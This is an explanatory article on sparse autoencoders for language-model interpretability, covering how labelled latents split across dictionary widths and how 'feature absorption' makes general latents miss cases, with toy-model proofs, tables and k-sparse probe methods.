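# Feature splitting and feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

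## Sparse autoencoders, their features and the labels people give them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. Each part is a unit that switches on for only some inputs. A person or another language model looks at text that switches the unit on and writes a short description, such as "Arabic script" or "starts with S". People rely on these descriptions when they search a model for a concept, watch for it while the model runs, or alter the unit to change the model's behaviour. Feature splitting and feature absorption are two ways the units can fail to match the concepts people expect. In splitting, several narrow units replace a broad one. In absorption, a unit that seems to match a general concept stays off for particular cases of it,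 though nothing in its description suggests these exceptions.

### Activations, directions and unreadable neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model produces a vector, which is a long list of numbers. These vectors are called the model's activations. Later layers work only from these activations, so if the model has detected that a word is French or begins with S, the activations must contain that information.

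Reading such a vector one number, or neuron, at a time is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They also looked for a neuron for Arabic script by searching the top twenty examples of each neuron. They found one neuron with a single Arabic example, alongside eighteen in English and one in Cyrillic. But a particular combination of many neurons tracked Arabic script well.

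The usual explanation is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with any neuron. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. On this view an activation vector $a$ is roughly a weighted sum,

$$a \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i,$$

where each $\phi_i$ is the direction of one feature, meaning a concept that the model represents, and $\alpha_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current token. The directions are crowded, for a reason that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. A model with more features than dimensions must let some directions overlap, and a readout of one feature then picks up a little of the others. A nonlinear readout can suppress much of this interference as long as each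 feature is absent from most inputs. Researchers call the arrangement superposition.

All of this is still a hypothesis. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports good support for the claim that some concepts are directions, but lists counterexamples to the claim that all of them are. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition either, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, even perpendicular feature directions produce polysemantic neurons if they don't line up with the neuron axes.

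Bricken and colleagues also tried to train models whose neurons are readable in the first place, but gave up on it. They explain why with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally likely features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token correctly and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Ordinary language-model training therefore favours the neuron that fires for two features, even without superposition. So they trained the model as usual and decomposed its activations afterwards.

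### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns an activation vector into another vector, usually a much longer one, that consists mostly of zeros, and then rebuilds the original from it. In the notation of Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, the two steps are

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat a = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

Here $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ are matrices, the $b$ terms are constant offsets, $\hat a$ is the reconstruction, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. In the simplest case $\sigma$ is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A single unit of the SAE is called a latent. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one latent, and a latent fires when its activation is above zero.

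A latent has two directions. Its encoder direction, a row of $W_{enc}$, determines when the latent fires and how strongly. When it fires, the latent adds its decoder direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, to the reconstruction. Absorption is possible because these two directions can differ.

The number of latents is the dictionary width. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, training on 8 billion activation vectors. Once latents outnumber dimensions, many different combinations could rebuild the same activation, and the training has to favour some over others. It favours combinations with few active latents. The standard loss, averaged over the training data, is

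$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which sums the sizes of all the latents' activations. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction quality and sparsity. People usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means higher sparsity.

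The L1 penalty has a side effect. Because it grows with the size of each firing, it pushes latents to fire more weakly than they should, which researchers call shrinkage. Later designs, which Barez and colleagues compare, separate the choice of which latents fire from the strength of the firing:

- A TopK SAE has no L1 term. For each token it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero, so whoever trains it picks the sparsity directly. A variant, BatchTopK, applies the budget to a whole batch of tokens, and some tokens then get more latents than others.
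- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. A value below the threshold becomes zero, and a value above it passes through at full size. Someone still has to tune a penalty coefficient during training.

Both kinds are widely used. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU. Llama Scope, a similar collection for Llama 3.1 8B, uses TopK.

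None of these training objectives includes a term for matching human concepts. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately from a few latents has met its objective, even if none of those latents corresponds to a concept people have named.

### Latents, features and what a label commits someone to

Early papers used "feature" both for a unit of the SAE and for a concept in the model, which makes it awkward to say that a unit doesn't match a concept. Chanin and colleagues call the unit a "latent" and reserve "feature" for an idealised concept that the model represents, which a latent may or may not track. Barez and colleagues are stricter, requiring a feature's activation both to predict the concept and to be causally relevant to it.

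Shi and colleagues cite an experiment with SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A dictionary full of latents with plausible descriptions is therefore rather weak evidence that the model uses the concepts described.

A label is the short description in words that a person or a model gives a latent. It has an extension, the set of inputs it covers, and the latent has one too, the set of inputs on which it fires. The difference between the two sets is the label-extension gap. Suppose someone labels a latent "starts with S" and checks it on 1,000 tokens, of which 50 start with S:

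| | Starts with S | Does not start with S | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent fires | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Latent stays silent | 10 | 948 | 958 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fit the label, here 40 of 42, or 95%. Recall is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the latent fires, here 40 of 50, or 80%, since it misses ten S-words. Researchers often combine the two into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 0.87 here. A labeller who reads only the 42 firings will think the latent is almost perfect, because all ten missed words are among the 958 tokens on which it doesn't fire, which labellers have no reason to read.

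Bricken and colleagues measured both quantities in 2023, calling precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity". Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script latent fired. That share ranged from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5, so a precision figure means little without its activation cut-off. Bricken and colleagues examined precision more carefully than recall because they mainly wanted to show that latents, unlike neurons, do not respond to unrelated things. This left recall less explored, and Chanin and colleagues note that even the more rigorous studies before theirs mostly measured precision alone.

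A person who labels a latent "starts with S" predicts that it will activate on S-words, both those in the sample and those nobody has looked at. If the label covered only the sample, it would just be an index to some examples. Bricken and colleagues set a similar standard. They say a description should make sense across diverse data, including artificial inputs written to test it, and should be consistent with the latent's effects on the model's output.

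A labeller can instead make a weaker claim. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Riggs Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes a latent that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. The label "some apostrophes" is true, but it doesn't specify which ones, so nobody can use it to conclude anything when the latent doesn't fire.

### Splitting and absorption

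In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrower latents where a smaller one has a single latent. For example, a latent for "starts with L" may split into one for capital L and one for lowercase l. Chanin and colleagues found such a pair in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, and the two together identified words starting with L clearly better than one alone.

Absorption involves a parent feature and a child feature that never occurs without it. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "short", since the word "short" always starts with S. One would expect a latent for each feature to fire on this word. Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma Scope SAE in which the main latent, which otherwise seemed to detect words starting with S, did not fire on "short". A latent for the word itself, called the absorbing latent, fired instead, and its decoder direction included a component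 of the "starts with S" direction.

Absorption is possible because a latent's encoder and decoder can differ. The main latent's decoder still represents "starts with S", but its encoder now detects "starts with S, unless the word is *short*". The absorbing latent's encoder detects "short", and its decoder adds both "short" and "starts with S". In the idealised case, this one active latent reconstructs the input exactly as well as two would have, and training rewards using fewer active latents, as Chanin and colleagues prove for a simple case. The reconstruction still contains the information about the first letter, but it now comes from a latent where nobody would look for it.

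Splitting is usually less of a problem than absorption. Someone searching for words that start with L finds both the uppercase and lowercase latents, can label each correctly, and can use them together when case doesn't matter. Some splits are more useful than others. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a latent for "bank" might split usefully into investment banks and river banks, or it might end up detecting the token "bank" in any context.

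After absorption, both labels look right, because the main latent fires only on S-words and the absorbing latent fires only on forms of "short". Neither list of examples shows that the main latent fails to fire on some S-words, or that the absorbing latent also represents "starts with S" for those words. The exceptions follow no rule that a person would think of, so a labeller cannot correct the label "starts with S" by adding a simple qualification.

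Chanin and colleagues classify absorption as a harmful kind of splitting, and the boundary between the two is not always sharp. A latent's failure to fire on a case its label covers does not by itself establish either. For example, if someone labels the lowercase latent "starts with L", it will miss every capitalised L word, and a better label fixes this. Absorption also requires a more specific latent to fire in the main latent's place and carry the parent feature's direction.

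### Where the two terms come from

Bricken and colleagues introduced feature splitting in October 2023. As they enlarged their dictionaries from 512 latents to 4,096 and then 16,384, the number of latents for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, rose from one to three and then to many more. They saw this as mostly good, because a small dictionary would summarize the model's features and a large one would show them in detail.

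In a random sample from the same paper, the Arabic-script latent failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and another latent specific to Arabic script fired on exactly those five. Bricken and colleagues described the latents as collaborating. In later terms, this could be called splitting, since both latents are recognisably about Arabic, or absorption, if the second latent's decoder carries the general Arabic-script direction. We can't tell which from the firing pattern alone. Bricken and colleagues also suspected, when discussing the hundreds of latents for "the" in different contexts, that the L1 penalty might push too far towards sparsity.

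Anthropic's report on a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, followed in May 2024 (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026). According to Chanin and colleagues, it was one of several works that noticed that latents had lower precision or recall than known tests for the same concepts, without a settled explanation. In September 2024, in the first version of *A is for Absorption*, they proposed an explanation for the low recall, which they named feature absorption. They reported it in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. By 2026, Barez and colleagues listed absorption as both a standard failure mode of SAEs and one of the usual measures for evaluating them.

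### What a labeller has to decide

Someone who wants to use a latent for "starts with S" first has to choose a dictionary, since its width and sparsity affect which latents exist and how much each covers. The labeller then reads examples and writes the label. To test the label, they need S-words from a source other than the latent's firings, such as a word list, because the firings can only reveal when the latent fires on words that don't start with S, not which S-words it misses.

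If the test finds missed cases, the label may be too broad, the concept may have split across several latents, or another latent may have absorbed it. The model may also never have represented the first letter of those tokens, in which case there was no feature for the SAE to learn. A label that is too broad needs narrowing, a split concept needs a group of latents in place of one, and absorption calls for a dictionary from a training method that produces less of it.

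How much recall a latent needs depends on its use. A recall of 80% may be enough for collecting examples of a concept to study. It would be a poor basis for an alarm that should sound whenever a model behaves deceptively, because the operator needs to be able to conclude from an inactive latent that the model is not being deceptive.

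## Why training for sparsity makes a general feature miss cases

A labeller can often predict, before testing, that a latent will miss some of the inputs its label covers. This is likely when the concept has narrower concepts that rarely or never occur without it, and training discourages having many active latents. Researchers can't easily show that these conditions cause absorption in a real language model, because nobody has a complete list of the model's features to compare a dictionary with. They therefore train an SAE on artificial activations built from features they have chosen, and look at which latents it learns.

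### A toy model with four known features

Chanin and colleagues chose four features, represented by unit vectors at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. Because there are fewer features than dimensions, superposition cannot cause any errors. Each artificial activation is the sum of the features present on that input, each at strength 1.0. One feature is present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents, one per feature, on 100 million activations with an L1 penalty.

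When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. Each latent fired for exactly one feature, and its decoder direction matched that feature's direction.

Chanin and colleagues then made a single change, allowing one of the 5% features to occur only when the 25% feature was also present. This made it a child of the 25% feature. The child still occurred 5% of the time overall, so it accompanied one in five occurrences of the parent. The SAE still recovered the two features that remained independent. The parent's latent kept the correct decoder direction, but it now fired only when the parent was present without the child. The child's latent fired whenever the child was present, and its decoder direction became the sum of the child's and parent's directions.

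*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same outcome for a larger hierarchy. The features form a tree in which each one can occur only if its parent does, just as a token can be a comma only if it is a punctuation mark. A standard SAE with as many latents as features learned parent latents that did not activate when one of their children was active.

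The latents for the independent features did not absorb the parent's direction because doing so would have caused reconstruction errors. The parent occurs 25% of the time, so an independent feature occurs without it three times out of four, and each time the reconstruction would contain a direction that was absent from the input. A child never occurs without its parent, so its latent can add the parent's direction every time without causing this error.

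### The cost of firing two latents

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss for such a pair. Let $\phi_1$ be the direction of the parent and $\phi_2$ that of the child, both of length one and at right angles. The proof considers two latents whose weights depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Main latent | $\phi_1 - \delta\phi_2$ | $\phi_1$ |
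| Child's latent | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_2 + \delta\phi_1$ |

Each latent tracks its own feature at $\delta = 0$, and absorption is complete at $\delta = 1$. The autoencoder has no bias terms and uses a ReLU, so a latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder direction with the input, or zero if that product is negative.

If the input is the parent alone, $\phi_1$, the main latent fires at strength 1 and the child's latent stays at zero, because $\phi_1 \cdot \phi_2 = 0$. The reconstruction is $\phi_1$, which is correct.

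If both features are present, the input is $\phi_1 + \phi_2$. The child's latent fires at strength 1, and the main latent fires at

$$(\phi_1 - \delta\phi_2)\cdot(\phi_1 + \phi_2) = 1 - \delta.$$

The reconstruction adds the two decoder directions at these strengths:

$$(1-\delta)\,\phi_1 + (\phi_2 + \delta\phi_1) = \phi_1 + \phi_2.$$

This is also correct for any value of $\delta$. As $\delta$ grows, the main latent contributes less of the parent's direction, and the child's latent makes up the difference exactly. This exchange would be impossible if a latent's encoder direction had to equal its decoder direction, so one proposed remedy is to tie the two together.

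The reconstruction term of the loss is therefore zero throughout, and only the L1 penalty depends on $\delta$. The activations add up to 1 when the parent is alone and to $2 - \delta$ when both features are present. If $p_{10}$ is the probability of the parent alone and $p_{11}$ that of both together, the average cost is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

It falls at a constant rate of $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ rises. As long as the child sometimes occurs, the loss is lowest at full absorption, however small the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is.

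In the toy model, $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20. The sparsity penalty is $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 = 0.30$ without absorption and $0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25$ with full absorption. The main latent then fires on 20% of inputs, while the parent is present on 25%, so the latent's recall falls from 100% to 80%. Its precision stays at 100% because it never fires without the parent.

### Decoder length and the number of active latents

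The proof does not fix the length of the decoder directions, so the saving might come from a longer direction rather than from absorption. At $\delta = 1$ the child's decoder direction is $\phi_2 + \phi_1$, which has length $\sqrt2$. A latent with a longer decoder direction can fire more weakly and still contribute as much, so an SAE could reduce its L1 cost almost to nothing by lengthening its decoder directions, without absorbing anything. Training procedures often prevent this by keeping every decoder direction at length one.

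Absorption still pays when the length is fixed. Shortening the child's decoder direction to length one means that its latent has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead of 1, and the average cost becomes

$$p_{11}\left(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}.$$

This also keeps falling from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, reaching about 0.27 in the toy model. The reduction is a little over half as large as before.

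| $\delta$ | Main latent's activation when both features are present | L1 cost, free decoder length | L1 cost, unit decoder length | Average number of active latents | Main latent's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.281 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.272 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.271 | 0.25 | 80% |

With unit-length decoders, no other weights can reconstruct these inputs perfectly with a smaller sum of activations. The activations must add up to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct, just as the steps of a walk must add up to at least the distance between its ends. The input $\phi_1 + \phi_2$ has length $\sqrt2$, and under full absorption a single latent reconstructs it with an activation of exactly $\sqrt2$, the minimum.

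The average number of active latents stays at 0.30 until $\delta$ reaches 1, because a latent that fires at 0.1 counts as active just like one that fires at 1.0. At full absorption, the main latent stops firing and the average drops to 0.25. Recall changes at the same point. Training with an L1 penalty therefore favours every small step towards absorption, while training with a penalty on the number of active latents favours only the last one. In a JumpReLU SAE, the last step comes before $\delta$ reaches 1, because the main latent stops firing once it falls below its threshold.

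### Partial absorption

Real features don't always occur at the same strength. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the strength of the parent vary around 1.0 and kept the child's fixed. The SAE learned the same kind of weights as before, but the main latent no longer fell silent every time the child was present:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Main latent's activation | Child's latent's activation |
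|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. It happens because the decoder direction of the child's latent contains parent and child in a fixed ratio, while their ratio in the inputs now varies. The main latent makes up any shortfall in the parent. If the decoder directions have length one, a latent that fires at 1.27 and supplies the child at strength 1.0 also supplies the parent at $\sqrt{1.27^2 - 1}$, or about 0.78. The main latent adds 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. At 0.75, the child's latent already supplies slightly too much of the parent, so the main latent adds nothing.

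The activation cut-off determines whether a labeller counts these inputs as missed cases. With a cut-off of zero, the main latent detects the parent in the second and third rows and misses it in the fourth. With a cut-off of 0.5, which a labeller might reasonably choose to exclude noise, it misses the parent in all three.

Chanin and colleagues also let the child occur without the parent in 5% of its occurrences. The main latent fired at 1.00 for the parent alone and at 0.67 when both were present. It missed no cases at a cut-off of zero, but the child's latent had still absorbed part of the parent's direction. When the child occurred alone, its latent fired at 0.95 and, again assuming unit-length decoders, added the parent's direction to the reconstruction at a strength of about 0.3, even though the parent was absent.

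These errors limit how far absorption goes in an imperfect hierarchy. With the weights from the proof, absorption lowers the penalty by $\lambda p_{11}\delta$ but adds a squared error of $p_{01}\delta^2$, where $p_{01}$ is the probability that the child occurs alone. Absorption can therefore go further when the penalty is heavier or the child rarely occurs without its parent. A few exceptions to the hierarchy are not enough reason for a labeller to dismiss the risk.

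### Absorption without an L1 penalty

The proof doesn't cover TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, but absorption can help them stay within their limit on active latents. When one latent replaces two, the SAE can activate another latent for a feature it would otherwise have left out of the reconstruction.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with a BatchTopK SAE and twelve features at right angles to one another. The parent occurred on 40% of inputs, the child on 60% of those, and each of the ten other features independently on 15% of all inputs. The SAE was limited to an average of two active latents per input. One figure caption gives the limit as twelve, presumably by mistake, since that would be enough for every feature at once. The weights of the parent's and the child's latents again showed clear absorption.

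The budget was too small for the true features. On average $10 \times 0.15 + 0.40 + 0.24 = 2.14$ of them are present on an input, and an SAE with one latent per feature would need that many active latents to reconstruct everything. Full absorption saves one latent whenever the child is present, which lowers the average to 1.90, just within the budget. The experiment shows that absorption doesn't depend on an L1 penalty, but not whether absorption would also appear with a budget comfortably above 2.14. Nobody knows how many features are present on a token in a language model, so we can't tell whether a given SAE's budget is large enough to represent them all separately. Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in TopK SAEs that they trained on the language model Llama 3.2 1B.

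### Predicting which labels will have missed cases

When absorption is complete, the main latent misses exactly those occurrences of the parent feature that come with an absorbed child. In the toy model, it misses one in five. In the BatchTopK experiment, the child accompanies 60% of the parent's occurrences, so complete absorption would reduce the main latent's recall to 40%. If a parent has several absorbed children that never occur together, the fraction missed is the sum of their shares.

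Suppose an SAE has a latent for "starts with S" and separate latents for ten common S-words, which together make up 30% of the S-words in ordinary text. If all ten absorb the first-letter feature completely, the main latent's recall is 70% on ordinary text but 99% on a list of 1,000 different S-words that includes those ten. Testing only on the word list would greatly overstate how well the latent works on real documents, so a recall figure should be reported with a description of the inputs used to measure it.

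The same reasoning explains why the missed cases look arbitrary. Absorption can happen only for words that have their own latent in the dictionary, and people do not choose which words get one. Common words should be the most likely to be missed, because absorption reduces the penalty in proportion to how often the word occurs. Absorption for "short", for example, reduces it more than absorption for a rare word starting with S.

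Labels for general categories are most at risk of missing cases, because many narrower concepts imply them, as "dog" implies "animal". Labels at the bottom of a hierarchy are safer. The child's latent in the toy model had perfect recall, although the extra direction in its decoder was a problem. A concept in the middle of a hierarchy can have both problems. "Dog" is a child of "animal" and a parent of "poodle", so a latent for dogs could absorb the animal feature and also miss poodles.

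Geometry also limits which exceptions a latent can make. A ReLU latent fires on everything on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such latent can fire on exactly a given set of inputs only if the smallest convex region around that set does not overlap the smallest closed convex region around all the other inputs. So a latent can fire on every S-word except "short" only if the activation for "short" lies outside the smallest convex region around the other S-words' activations. The toy model meets this condition because the child feature adds a direction that is absent when the parent occurs without it. A word whose activation is a weighted average of other S-words' activations would not meet it.

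### What the toy models leave open

The proof compares only weights within one family, which Chanin and colleagues chose for it. Shi and colleagues point out that it assumes perpendicular features of fixed strength and no offsets, and that it does not establish that the best possible SAE absorbs. The walk-length argument partly closes this gap, but it covers only SAEs that reconstruct their inputs exactly, whereas the best SAE under a positive penalty trades a little accuracy for lower activations.

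Even when a lower loss exists, training may not reach it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that hierarchical concepts produce absorption patterns that are partial minima. As long as the same latents fire on the same features, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the loss, so training that arrives at such a pattern may stay there. The paper's loss contains only the reconstruction error, which is another reason not to blame absorption on the L1 penalty alone. However, the analysis uses an approximation that counts only inputs with a single active feature, so it fits very sparse data best.

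In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) reports an experiment in which SAEs did not reach the predicted solution. The artificial data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with some features in parent-child pairs. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty and unit-length decoders, varying the share of features in such pairs, the penalty and the dictionary width. No SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent whose decoder direction merged two features, as a fully absorbing latent's would. The SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but the share of latents active on an input was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features, and most latents pointed in directions unlike any feature's. Training one group for twice as long made almost no difference. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more usual procedure, also produced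 no full recoveries or merges.

The SAEs failed in the same way when the data had no parent-child pairs, so this result does not show that hierarchies are harmless. The data were too hard for the SAEs with or without a hierarchy. Each input contained about eight features, in a space with a quarter as many dimensions as features. An SAE has to learn a main latent for the parent before that latent can miss cases. The experiment does show that the loss alone does not predict what an SAE will learn, so a labeller should use the theory to choose which labels to test, then test them.

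The toy model's parent and child features can be replaced by another pair that produces exactly the same activations, which makes it harder to call absorption an error. One feature in this pair has direction $\phi_1$ and is present on 20% of inputs, the other has direction $\phi_1 + \phi_2$ and is present on 5%, and the two never occur together. The absorbing SAE recovers both of these features perfectly. It counts as wrong only because Chanin and colleagues decided in advance what the features were, and nobody has made that decision for a language model. Under either description, the general latent still misses cases that its label covers. But the activations alone do not show that the model represents the first letter of "short" as a separate feature.

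### A different event with the same name

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a formula for when absorption becomes the solution with the lower training loss. However, it uses "absorption" to mean something different, the collapse of a parent and its children into one shared direction. For example, a dictionary might have a single latent for fruit and none for apples, bananas or pears.

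In their model each child's direction is the parent's direction plus a component of its own. These components have size $\alpha$ and are at right angles to the parent and to one another. An input may contain several children at once, and $k$ is their number. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a cost of $\lambda$ for each active latent. There are two ways to represent such an input:

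- With one latent for each child, the reconstruction is exact and $k$ latents are active, so the total cost is $\lambda k$.
- With only a latent for the parent, one latent is active and the reconstruction loses what distinguishes the children, so the total cost is $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$.

The costs are equal at the boundary

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1},$$

and above it the parent's latent alone is cheaper. For two active children and $\alpha = 0.5$ the boundary is $0.25 \times 2 / 1 = 0.5$, where either choice costs 1.0.

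Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data with 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha$. The penalty at which the parent's latent gave a lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children was always within 15% of the prediction. Because this test compares the same two losses as the formula and doesn't train any SAE, it confirms that one typical value of $k$ can stand in for a varying number of children, but not that SAEs behave this way. Zhang and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs in 16 settings, and in 12 of these the change came within one step of the predicted budget. In the other four, all with families of 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for what distinguishes the children.

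The formula did worse on a real model, the small language model Pythia-160m. Zhang and colleagues had defined success in advance as a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but they found +0.41, which they attributed largely to differences in family size. They then developed another measure, based on the decoder directions of whole families of words, and found correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers on held-out families. These results are evidence that dictionaries reflect word hierarchies, although the researchers devised this measure after the first one had failed.

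None of this predicts the missed cases of a label such as "starts with S", as Zhang and colleagues state. When only one child is active, as with the single-word token "short", using the child's latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss and using the parent's adds $\lambda + \alpha^2$, so the collapse never lowers the loss. They attribute such missed cases to an L1 penalty, which is hard to reconcile with the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in a BatchTopK SAE.

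In the collapse that Zhang and colleagues describe, the general latent survives and could fire on every kind of fruit, so the label "fruit" may have excellent recall, but a labeller will find no latent for apples. In the absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe, the latent for apples survives, but the latent labelled "fruit" doesn't fire on apples.

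## Choosing dictionary width and sparsity, and how features split

Someone who wants a latent for "starts with S" usually picks from dictionaries that others have trained. For a single layer of Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope offers dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at several values of L0. A label that fits a latent in one of these dictionaries may not fit any latent in another.

### How latents split as the dictionary grows

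In the base64 example from Bricken and colleagues, the single latent at a width of 512 seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string, so the label "base64" would have fitted it well. The three latents at a width of 4,096 together covered about the same tokens. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The third latent's pattern wasn't obvious until the researchers noticed its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

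The label "base64" would have good precision but poor recall for any of these three latents. The missed cases follow a rule, unlike those in absorption, but nobody would find the third latent's rule without decoding the strings.

Finer latents can also differ in their effect on the model's predictions. The 512-latent dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which raised the probability of general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary had several narrower latents for "the". One for machine-learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra raised that of "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory raised that of "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

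Bricken and colleagues traced such families by linking two latents from different dictionaries if their activations were similar enough on the tokens where either fired. Latents at one width both split and merged to form those at the next, so the links did not form a tree. A labeller therefore can't assume that each latent in a wide dictionary is a subdivision of one in a narrow dictionary.

Bricken and colleagues view a small dictionary as a summary of some ideal set of features. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return this set, and that many of its features would lie in tight clusters of similar directions, which a smaller dictionary would cover with fewer latents. If they are right, finding the correct number of latents matters less than one might expect.

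*Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents for the model's middle layer. Such wide dictionaries are needed partly to represent rare concepts. If a concept has strength 1, a latent that supplies its direction removes a squared error of about 1 each time the concept occurs, so the average reduction per token is about equal to the concept's frequency. A latent for a concept that occurs once in a thousand tokens therefore reduces the average error a thousand times as much as a latent for one that occurs once in a million. When there are too few latents for every concept, the rare concept is likely to have none of its own, and the labeller will find only a broader latent that happens to fire on it.

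The amount of training data sets another limit. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about eight times in the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used, and adding latents would not help much with so few examples.

### Detecting a split with a probe

A labeller can look for a split within a single dictionary, without comparing widths. Chanin and colleagues did so with k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that may use only $k$ latents. For a label such as "starts with L", the procedure is:

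1. Collect tokens whose first letter is known, and set 20% of them aside for testing. Chanin and colleagues used single tokens made of English letters and placed each in a prompt that asks for its first letter.
2. Train a classifier on the activations of all the latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
3. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights and train an ordinary classifier on those alone.
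4. Measure F1 on the test tokens, and repeat with $k$ increased by one.

They count a split when adding one latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.

In the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, using two latents instead of one ($k=2$ instead of $k=1$) raised F1 for "starts with L" by about 0.08. Each further latent added less than 0.01. The two useful latents were 7112, for lowercase l, and 7657, for capital L. Examples for the capital latent include "LIFT" and "Louise". The lowercase latent also fires on "la" in the middle of the word "naplaćuje", so its label has to refer to tokens, not words.

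For the letter N in the same dictionary, each additional latent raised F1 by less than 0.01, and Chanin and colleagues concluded that N had not split. A dictionary can split the feature for one letter but not another, so a labeller has to check each letter separately.

Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 by judgement after inspecting plots like these two, and report that anything between 0.01 and 0.05 works about as well. Whether a latent passes the threshold depends on the tokens in the test. Suppose the best latent has perfect precision and a recall of 80%, for an F1 of 0.889. A second latent that covers another 5% of the L-tokens raises F1 to 0.919, just enough to count as a split. A latent for a single word on a list of 1,000 L-words would raise F1 by less than 0.001.

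This is why the test can separate splitting from absorption on a vocabulary list, where each word appears once. In running text, a single common word might make up 5% of the tokens that start with its letter. The latent for that word could then be mistaken for half of a split, although its label would be one word rather than a kind of word. A labeller should read examples of every latent the probe adds before accepting it as part of a group.

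Width is not the only influence on splitting. Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter at lower L0.

### How L0 moves precision and recall

Chanin and colleagues compared single latents across many dictionaries by training an ordinary linear probe for each letter on the model's activations. In each dictionary, they then chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's. Usually only one or two latents were plausible candidates, and choosing the latent with a k-sparse probe at $k=1$ gave nearly the same results.

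These latents tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. Part of the reason is probably the threshold above which a latent fires. A higher threshold removes weak firings, which are often wrong, as they were for the Arabic-script latent. But some are correct, and removing them lowers recall. Absorption, which is more common at low L0, lowers recall further.

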